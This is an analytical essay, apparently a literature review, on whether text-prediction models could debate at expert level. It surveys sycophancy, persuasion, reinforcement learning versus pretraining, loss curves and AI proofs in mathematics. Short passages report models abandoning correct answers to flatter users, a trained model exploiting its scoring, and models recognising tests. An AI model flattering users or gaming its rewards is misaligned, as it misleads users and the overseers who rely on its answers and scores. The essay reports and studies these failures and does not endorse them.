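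Physicists also rely on what they have heard when they decide what to ignore. Collins once sent several of them a professional-looking paper from the fringe of their field, and they dismissed it partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might dismiss it too, based on patterns in published text, but they point out that those patterns would also count against every radical new idea.

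This handicap matters more for research than for Ngo's debate. Economists have published arguments about inflation for centuries, and a model can read them. It misses researchers' conversations about results that nobody has written up, which a researcher needs but a debater can usually do without. Collins and Thorne similarly say that models match or surpass PhD students at reviewing the literature, but not at original thought.

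Collins and Thorne also tried to show that models fail as soon as a question is new. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant hoping to win a car chooses one of three boxes. One contains the car and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers her the chance to switch. She should switch, because that wins the car two times in three. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne gave 20 models a version in which the players were survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 recommended switching. Ten people who explained their answers all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. A contestant who wants a goat should keep her first box, because it contains a goat two times in three.

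The comparison was not quite even. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and set aside four, two of them because they gave no explanation, but they kept models' answers that ignored the apocalypse. People may also have guessed that a researcher would mention an apocalypse only for a reason. Still, even if all four discarded replies had missed the point, people would have succeeded in ten of 14 replies, far better than the models' none of 20.

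Collins and Thorne's explanation is less convincing than the result. They say that models seem to get cleverer because people write down solutions to new problems, and they predict that models will solve the apocalypse puzzle in a year or two because people will have discussed it. This lets them treat any failure as evidence that models don't understand, while attributing any success to somebody having published the answer. But one of Collins's own tests doesn't fit this explanation. After models had solved a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors, which they had at first failed, he invented another in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne call this a puzzle, but it looks more like a model applying what it has learned to a case that nobody had written about.

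*More problems of large language models* (2026), from the same line of research, sorts the failures of models into 13 kinds, three of which concern reflexivity. People consider how much they know about a subject before they make claims about it, and Collins and Thorne say that models don't. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this mattered. The researchers told a group of models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses circling a neutron star of 10, and asked for a paper about it. A neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models noticed. None noticed that the waves from such a heavy black hole would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect.

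An expert would have objected before writing anything. But the researchers had asked for a paper, not criticism, so some models may have been able to state the limits even though they didn't apply them. Similarly, the commercial models in Vafa and colleagues' study could state Newton's law but didn't apply it.

### What a layperson can infer from a debate

Ngo didn't say who would decide whether GPT-N's position was reasonable. A professor can compare its claims with what she already believes, but most people listening to an argument about monetary policy can't. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how such a listener could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He defined an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, more than most people have, and can use them to find true answers to new questions.

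Goldman described five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to decide which expert to trust: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar assessments, signs of bias, and track records. She can't check many of the claims in the arguments, but she may notice that one side answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thought this could give her an indirect reason to trust the better debater, though he warned that people can learn to reply quickly and smoothly without knowing more.

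This indirect evidence is especially weak for a language model, because it can produce a smooth reply to any objection, good or bad. Collins, Grote and colleagues showed this with the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism and that no accepted theory explains. They gave one version of GPT-5.1 ten fringe papers on the constant and told it to treat them as authoritative and not compare them with mainstream work. They then asked both this version and the ordinary one whether, for example, the constant could be derived from the best way to pack objects together, and the altered version said it could.

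On four such questions, two physicists gave the ordinary version an average of 7.6 out of 10 and the altered version 0.25. The altered version's answers were still fluent and detailed, and Collins and colleagues saw no reason why a non-specialist would doubt them, though they did not test this on non-specialists. The physicists had chosen the fringe papers, so they almost certainly knew which version they were marking, but bias is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The experiment shows that a listener can't use fluency to tell knowledge from nonsense. It doesn't measure what GPT-5.1 knows about physics, because the model was wrong only where people had told it to be.

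Agreement among experts is better evidence if they reached their views independently. Suppose two economists are each three times as likely to make a claim when it is true as when it is false. If they reach it independently, their agreement multiplies the odds in its favour by nine. If one repeats the other, the odds only triple. Goldman made this point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. The point also applies to the 20 models that all recommended switching boxes, since they had learned from much the same text.

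Goldman thought that a person's past record might be a layperson's best evidence of expertise. A layperson can't follow the calculations behind an eclipse forecast, but can look at the sky on the day. A debate about what a policy will do is usually over long before anybody can check the predictions, so doing well in it is poor evidence of one part of expertise, the ability to find true answers to new questions.

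### From the exam to the debate

When a model takes an exam, a professor can judge its arguments. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a midterm from his labour economics course, which asked students to say whether claims were true and explain why. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D. Caplan then bet Matthew Barnett, a forecasting researcher, that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams before the end of January 2029. Two months later GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73, an A.

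Caplan had published the questions and his suggested answers with the first result, so GPT-4 might have read them. He then gave it an unpublished midterm, a simple way to separate knowledge of the subject from memory of particular answers, and it got another A. But Caplan was still asking about economics that he already knew, and nobody argued with GPT-4's answers.

A debate can go further if the professor changes the case in a way that makes the usual answer wrong. Suppose a model claims that a modest minimum wage need not destroy jobs. The professor objects that companies buy less of anything that becomes more expensive. The stock reply is that a company may have power over local wages. Say that each worker produces $20 an hour for the only large employer in town, and that 10(w − 5) people are willing to work there for w dollars an hour. If it pays everyone the same, its hourly profit is

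10(w − 5)(20 − w)

Profit is highest at a wage of $12.50, with 75 workers. The company doesn't hire more because it would have to raise everybody's pay to attract them. If the law sets a minimum of $15, the company has to pay everybody that much anyway. A hundred people now want to work there, and the company gains by employing them all, so the minimum wage has created 25 jobs.

A model could take all of this from a textbook. Now the professor says that the company uses software to offer each person the lowest wage he or she will accept. The stock reply, that a $15 minimum wage creates 25 jobs, is now wrong. Hiring one more person no longer means paying the others more, so even without a minimum wage the company employs all 150 people who will work for $20 or less. A $15 minimum therefore creates no jobs, and it destroys none because every worker still produces at least as much as the company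 pays. It does transfer $500 an hour to the 100 workers who were earning less than $15.

To defend its position, the model has to stop claiming that a modest minimum wage creates jobs and claim only that it need not destroy any. A listener who knew no economics might find the stock reply just as convincing, while a professor could check the corrected reply with a few lines of arithmetic. Economists have already written about companies that pay each worker differently, so an examiner would need to make stranger changes to be confident that the model was working out its answer rather than recalling it. Even that test would not show how real companies set wages.

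### Giving way to bad arguments

A debater also has to keep a correct position when the objection is bad. In 2023 Boshi Wang, Xiang Yue and Huan Sun took questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly and had a simulated user argue for a wrong answer. ChatGPT gave up the correct answer in 22% to over 70% of cases, depending on the type of question. The arguments that changed its answer were often absurd, and it changed its answer fairly often even where its confidence had been high.

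If a student gave up a correct solution because of an absurd objection, a teacher would suspect that she had never understood it. A model that does the same may instead have learned to give way during training. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and in 2023 researchers at Anthropic found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake to a correct one. Training on such ratings rewards a model for giving way, whether or not it has the knowledge to defend its answer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

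A good debater should give way to a good objection, so counting how often a model changes its mind isn't enough. In 2025 Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged the answers of three models, including GPT-4o, to mathematical and medical questions. The models gave way in 58.2% of cases, changing to a correct answer in 43.5% of all cases and to an incorrect one in 14.7%. This looks better than ChatGPT's record in 2023, but a model that simply agreed with every objection would also correct many of its mistakes. To show that it was weighing the objections, a model would have to give way much more often to good ones than to equally confident bad ones.

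Developers have since replaced all these models. The failures show that in 2023 a model could state a position well but be unable to hold it, so good exam marks did not guarantee success in Ngo's debate.

### Arguments between scientists

Much of the progress since then has come from training models to reason through problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) tests whether this ability carries over to scientific argument, using five models and seven tasks based on research papers, peer reviews and grant proposals. Four of the tasks required the model to classify sentences. The strongest of the five models were OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

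| Task | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Find the testable claims in a grant summary | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Say whether a sentence supports a claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant | 99.0% | 94.5% |
| Say whether relevant evidence supports or refutes a claim | 86.0% | 86.5% |
| Say whether an author's reply agrees with a reviewer, disputes the point or makes no argument | 49.5% | 32.5% |

Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona conclude from the low scores in the last row that even strong reasoning models struggle with scientific argument. Guessing would yield about 33%. But the labels in this task can be hard to justify. In an example from the paper, a reviewer worries that the training and test data may overlap and asks how the authors built a reconstruction. The authors reply that every valid output remains valid after rotation, scaling and translation. According to the official label, this sentence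 agrees with the reviewer. It's hard to see how an expert would know that from the two passages, so some of the models' errors may be disagreements about labelling.

The high scores need just as much care to interpret. In the task in the second row, the correct answer is "irrelevant" about 98% of the time. A small model that the researchers trained scored 99.5% on it, but its F1 score, which gives equal weight to all three kinds of answer, was only 33.25%, the same as a program would get by always answering "irrelevant". The F1 score of o3 was somewhat better, at 49.8%.

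The task closest to Ngo's debate was replying to a reviewer's criticism. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona scored each reply by its similarity to one they treated as correct. For similarity of meaning, o3 scored 84.3 on replies and 83.9 on summaries of reviews, which hardly supports their statement that models can reorganise arguments but not construct them. For shared word sequences, it scored lower on replies (9.9) than on summaries (14.0).

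Neither measure shows whether a reply answers the criticism. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer complains that the authors have not explained why their problem matters, and in the reference reply they thank the reviewer and promise to revise the introduction. A model that defended the work with a good reason would score lower than one that politely gave in.

Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona then trained small models, first on worked examples of reasoning and later with reinforcement learning. One with three billion parameters beat o3 at identifying agreement and dispute, although their best score was only about 65%. They conclude that scientific argument does not emerge from scale and that developers have to teach it explicitly. But the small model may instead have learned how these particular datasets assign labels, which would explain the results equally well. The researchers similarly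 suspected that a one-billion-parameter model was exploiting weaknesses in the scoring, after its accuracy at finding claims rose from 84.75% to 99% when they stopped rewarding it for consistent reasoning.

They used no human judges and acknowledge that automatic scores may miss what makes an argument good. Their study is therefore weak evidence about whether o3 could have held a position against an expert, and even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

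### Persuading people and being right

If the audience decided who had won, a model could win without being right. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 language models about political questions. Further training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more so. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

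Accurate arguments can also persuade, though. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo argue with about 2,200 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

Very accurate arguments and rather inaccurate ones can thus both change people's opinions. Audiences seem to respond to the amount of apparent evidence, which is reasonable when a speaker has to work to find it. But a model can supply a dozen facts as easily as one, and few listeners will check any of them. An audience vote after Ngo's debate would measure persuasion, and only an expert could say whether the position was reasonable.

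### Whether the professor has met GPT-N

Ngo's version of the hypothetical, in which the model uses points it has read elsewhere, has very probably come true. GPT-4 was already getting As on a professor's unpublished exam in 2023, and models have improved greatly since. Collins and Thorne think the intelligence lies in the people who wrote the text, but they rate models at least as highly as PhD students at reviewing what others have written. It is still unclear how well current models would defend a position against an economist who pressed them for an hour. Models abandoned their positions in some experiments, but those experiments used simulated users and models from 2023 to 2025. All these models have had training beyond text prediction, so none of them is GPT-N itself.

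In Yudkowsky's alternative, the model makes good points that no professor has ever made. Neither Caplan's exam nor any of the debate experiments was designed to test whether a point was new.

Collins's career supports Yudkowsky's claim that somebody can argue at an expert level without being able to do the science. It gives less support to his further claim that arguing well brings no scientific ability at all. Collins and Evans believe that most of nearly all expertise is interactional, because people need to be fluent in a field before they can learn to contribute to it. A PhD student who can answer the objections in her field still has to learn to do research, but she is much closer to it than somebody who can't follow them. A model that can answer them may also be closer, unless its kind of fluency doesn't help it learn to do research.

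## How much of today's ability comes from text prediction

Developers first train language models to predict text, a stage they call pretraining, and then train them to solve problems using reinforcement learning. Ngo's GPT-N would have had only the pretraining. The abilities of today's models are therefore evidence about GPT-N only to the extent that the models had them, or nearly had them, when pretraining ended.

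### What reinforcement learning, reasoning and tools change

Pretraining gives a model a target at every token. An essay of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 corrections, and each pushes the model towards what the writer wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solution and a program marks the answer right or wrong. A solution of 10,000 tokens may get just one mark, which carries at most one bit of information. But the mark doesn't depend on what anybody has written, so the model can succeed with a method that appears in no text.

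In a common version, which DeepSeek used for R1, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a score

A = (r − m)/s

where r is its reward, m is the average reward for that group of attempts and s is their standard deviation. Suppose four attempts out of 16 are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. Then m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so the right attempts score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A base model that solves a problem once in a million attempts would need about 60,000 groups of 16 to produce one success, so this kind of training has to start from things the base model sometimes does.

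Each token of reasoning that a model writes before it answers adds more computation. A base model can write out its reasoning too, but it has few examples of false starts and corrections to imitate, because people seldom publish them. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever reasoning leads to right answers.

When a model uses a tool, such as running a program or searching the web, the result becomes part of the text it is continuing. The model can therefore use information it didn't learn in training.

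A model with all three could therefore succeed where its base model would have failed completely. It could also succeed because its base model was already nearly able to. These two possibilities have opposite implications for GPT-N.

### Many attempts at the same problem

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives a common view, that pretraining supplies knowledge and later training lets the model access it. If that is right, a base model should already be able to solve the problems it can solve after later training, only less reliably.

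*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) used problems in mathematics, programming and images to compare base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

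The models with further training did better than the base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models did better when given many attempts. On Minerva, a set of university science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

A trained model can do better than its base model with one attempt per problem but worse with many. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves eight of them in 80% of attempts and never solves the other two. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 64% and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves only eight, while the base model will probably solve all ten.

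Yue and colleagues also calculated how likely the base models were to write the trained models' solutions, and found that the solutions were well within the base models' range. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model".

When k is large, a model has many attempts at each problem and can reach the right answer by luck. Answers in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read a base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it had rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues required correct reasoning, as judged by another model, as well as a correct answer, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of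 its base model on AIME even at 1,024 attempts.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as an ability being in the base model. A base model gives every possible text some probability, including proofs that nobody has found, so saying that an ability is already there means little without a limit on the number of attempts. A model may be able to do each step of a task some of the time but, in practice, be unable to complete the whole task. If a task has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will complete the task about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 90%, the model will complete the task about 35% of the time.

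Someone or something also has to identify the correct attempt. Picking one correct answer out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, and in these experiments the marking program supplied that information. An economist with 1,000 explanations of the last recession, one of them correct, would have no such program. A high pass@k is therefore a sign of scientific ability mainly in fields where answers are easy to check.

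### Getting better answers without training

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) did without the marking program as well. They changed only how they sampled answers from a base model. If the model assigns probability p to a complete answer, their method picks that answer with probability proportional to p^α. They set α to 4 in the main experiments.

Favouring likely complete answers differs from the usual practice of favouring likely tokens one at a time. Suppose a model begins a solution in way A 60% of the time and then has ten equally likely ways to continue, so each full answer has a probability of 0.06. It begins in way B 40% of the time and always continues the same way, so that full answer has a probability of 0.4. If the probabilities of the first token are raised to the fourth power, the model chooses A 84% of the time. If the probabilities of complete answers are raised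 to the fourth power instead, it chooses B 99.5% of the time. The method therefore favours openings that leave little uncertainty about how to continue.

Nobody can compute p^α for every possible answer, so the program approximates it. It writes an answer, cuts it at some point, writes a new ending, and chooses which version to keep using a rule based on their probabilities. It repeats this many times.

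On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the model's 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On a set of programming tasks, it scored 57.3%, slightly above the 53.7% of the version trained with reinforcement learning. Favouring likely tokens one at a time was enough to reach 69.0% on MATH500, so most of the gain there came from avoiding unlikely tokens.

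Qwen2.5's training data seems to have included the test questions, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that the base model could reason all along. When Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 question, it completed 54.6% of them word for word, but none from a set published after its release. Rulin Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards raised its MATH500 score by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards, while models from other families gained little or nothing. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had whatever they brought out. Some of that may have been mathematical skill, and some was probably memory, as with Yudkowsky's man who had read the argument the day before.

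Results from 2026 are less favourable to the method. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a test on AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, a later and smaller model. With eight attempts at each of 30 problems from 2025, the method gave 33 correct answers (13.75%), against 23 (9.58%) for ordinary sampling. Always choosing the most likely token did about as well as the method, at 13.33%. On 90 problems from the three years before, there was no gain. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled. Repeating a sentence is often a very probable way to continue a text, so a method that looks for probable text will sometimes produce repetition.

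The paper's subtitle credits reinforcement learning with "a few decisions the base model would not make". Researchers trying to improve Karan and Du's method now also focus on a few decisions. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) describes a version that cuts answers where the base model is least certain of the next token, and reports that this gets more reasoning out of the model. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) describes another that uses most of its computation at such points. A base model appears able to write most of a good solution, and whether it does seems to depend on a few choices. The researchers who credit reinforcement learning and those improving the sampling method disagree about whether the base model's own probabilities are a good enough guide to those choices.

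### What longer training adds

Yue and colleagues tested models after a particular amount of training, and more training might achieve more. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, which covered mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the original model failed on every attempt, while the trained one succeeded nearly every time. Gains were smallest where the original model was already strong, which included much of the mathematics. This fits fairly well with Yue and colleagues' findings, since they had focused on subjects that are common in the training text.

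However, the original model had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so it had benefited from that model's reinforcement learning. This was therefore not quite a comparison with a text predictor.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if the problems come in a suitable order. The scoring rule above suggests why order should matter. A model that never solves eight-step problems learns nothing from them. If it sometimes solves two-step problems, it can learn from those first, then from four-step problems, and may eventually solve eight-step ones often enough to learn from them too.

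Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did add new ways of reasoning. Distillation is ordinary text prediction applied to different text. So base models may have reasoned poorly less because of prediction than because people mostly publish finished arguments. Text that showed the intermediate steps might have taught GPT-N much more, but somebody would have had to produce it first.

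### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the nearest thing to a test of Ngo's hypothetical. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time, trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. It correctly answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions, compared with 38.2% for the earlier GPT-4o. On AIME mathematics problems from 2024, it scored 36.7%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. Better prediction had improved mathematics as well as memory, as Ngo's view would suggest. But o3-mini, a small model trained to reason, scored 87.3% on the same problems, and GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token.

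GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less computing power in training than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model. OpenAI chose to spend its money where it expected the most improvement, which doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working.

### How much text is left

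Some people thought pretraining would stall because developers would run out of text. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032. For comparison, Alibaba trained Qwen3 in 2025 on 36 trillion tokens, some of them written by other models. Developers can also reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on new text.

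The limited supply of text has little effect on average loss. Under either set of constants for the Chinchilla formula, it would add only 0.01 to 0.04 nats per token to the loss of a model trained once on all 300 trillion tokens. Scarcity is more serious in specialised subjects. If one token in 100,000 comes from expert economics, the whole stock contains three billion such tokens, and developers can't get more by collecting text on other subjects.

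Text written by models can stretch the supply of training text. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, compared training with ten passes over the same factual text to training with one pass over each of ten rewordings. The score on factual questions was 23.8% with the repeated text and 28.9% with the rewordings. Rewording adds no facts, but it seems to help a model learn the ones already in the text. However, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models degrade over several generations if each is trained only on the output of the last. Other researchers found that keeping the human text in the mixture largely prevents this.

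Checking synthetic text can also add new information to it. When a model writes 1,000 solutions and a program keeps only the correct one, the remaining text includes information from the program. A base model trained on a lot of such text has learned by prediction alone, but partly from the results of reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't tell how much of this text the newest base models were trained on, so those models are poor stand-ins for a GPT-N trained on human writing.

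### The loss starts falling faster

OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026. The company published losses for 13 base models, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, apart from GPT-4.5, therefore came from later stages of training.

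The reasons for the change are uncertain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the sudden improvement came from OpenAI catching up and may not continue. Mowshowitz also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which could affect the comparison.

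Size alone doesn't seem to explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster in 2026. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That limit is about 170 times the computation used to train Chinchilla, and a billionth of the 10^35 operations that some had estimated a model would need to write a scientific paper. Kaplan, McCandlish's co-author on the 2020 scaling paper, attributes most of the growth in ability to better algorithms. These models don't test Yudkowsky's doubt that adding layers to GPT-3's design would reach human level, because their developers improved the method as well as the scale.

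### Perplexity as a measure of ability

OpenAI published its losses as part of a proposal. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to go on. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

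Pachocki favors perplexity as a measure because ordinary benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, while the loss has remained usable for years and new abilities have arrived as it fell. He expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). He also concedes that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Yudkowsky, as quoted by Mowshowitz, responded that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on the scale. If so, a developer can use the loss to forecast that a model will be more capable, but not that it will start doing science.

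OpenAI measured these losses on source code from its own codebase. A lower loss means that a model predicts this code better, but it isn't direct evidence of the model's ability in economics.

Kaplan replied with Anthropic's loss figures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool. He compared both companies' losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

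| Model | Loss on its developer's test data | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

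o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The models with much lower losses do all have much higher scores, but they are also newer and have had more reinforcement learning, so the table can't show how much of the rise came from text prediction.

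GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 give the clearest comparison because OpenAI trained neither to reason at length. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is ten points higher. If lower loss always raised the score at that rate, and reasoning always added the 22 points it added for o3, GPT-6.2 Astra would score about 200, but it scores 176.4. Either a given fall in loss now raises the score by less, or pretraining and reinforcement learning partly supply the same ability, so their gains don't simply add up. One would expect the second if reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things its base model could sometimes do, because a better base model is already more reliable.

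METR found a similar mismatch over time. Progress on the capability index did not speed up nearly as much in 2026 as progress on OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers have suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The index had sped up earlier, when the loss was nearly flat. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, its growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observed in late 2026 that OpenAI's models had accounted for that change, and that Anthropic's had sped up similarly only in late 2025. He suspects that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. This makes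 prediction look less important to the recent gains than Pachocki suggests. So does Ivanov's estimate that openly available models improve about half as fast at a fixed perplexity, though its range is 35% to 75% and he isn't sure it applies to closed models.

Kaplan has two more objections to a limit based on loss. First, customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for instance by changing how it ends training. Second, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Among four recent Claude models that went through later training together, those with stronger base models behaved somewhat better in Anthropic's automated tests, though Kaplan calls this preliminary and notes that the best-behaved model was also the most likely to recognise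 a test.

Pretraining may still be important even if these objections are right. Pachocki told SiliconANGLE that "with improved pretraining performance, we also see the models become much smarter", even when they write out no reasoning. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI's models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. This is probably the best evidence in the dispute that prediction itself is still adding ability, because it excludes the long written reasoning that o3 relied on. But reinforcement learning has still changed the models' parameters, so these results don't come from GPT-N.

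## What AI proofs in mathematics say about the dispute

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed nanotechnology in 2021, they roughly agreed about mathematics. Ngo made what he called an advance prediction that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". He expected mathematics to require new AI techniques, but a smaller change than the one from chess programs to Go programs. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go, and remarked that machines had mastered Go but not mathematics. He would have been astonished to learn that keeping up with the frontier of mathematics was harder than developing nanotechnology.

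Yudkowsky had been more specific in a September comment on the document where Ngo predicted that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems, and at many kinds of scientific research, while still far from general intelligence. Yudkowsky was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", but not with the idea of such an AI designing molecular machinery, which he considered a different order of problem.

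Neither man gave a date, and most people who did gave one that was far too late. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on 20 November 2026. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that one might come in 2050 (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035, as Yudkowsky pointed out in a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026).

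### Thirty-two problems in six months

The run of results began in May 2026, when an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly famous problem a language model had solved. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems. In October it released hundreds of results at once. Williams puts the number at 706. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that *Quanta Magazine* counted 377, most of which came from a single prompt.

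In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of AI's results were counterexamples, which a computer can search for mechanically, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

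One of OpenAI's October results concerned Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. To solve a Millennium Prize problem, mathematicians must prove that this theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the first half, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. The mass gap was still unproven late that month, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

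In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues) also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof. A reader who doesn't know that work will credit the model with ideas it found in the literature. Computer checking doesn't ease Ngo's worry about verifying new points, because it tests whether a step is valid regardless of who thought of it first.

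### An algorithm that contradicted the literature

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is easier to assess for novelty. The hypothesis is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Given n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false or C is true", the solver has to find out whether any assignment satisfies them all. Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

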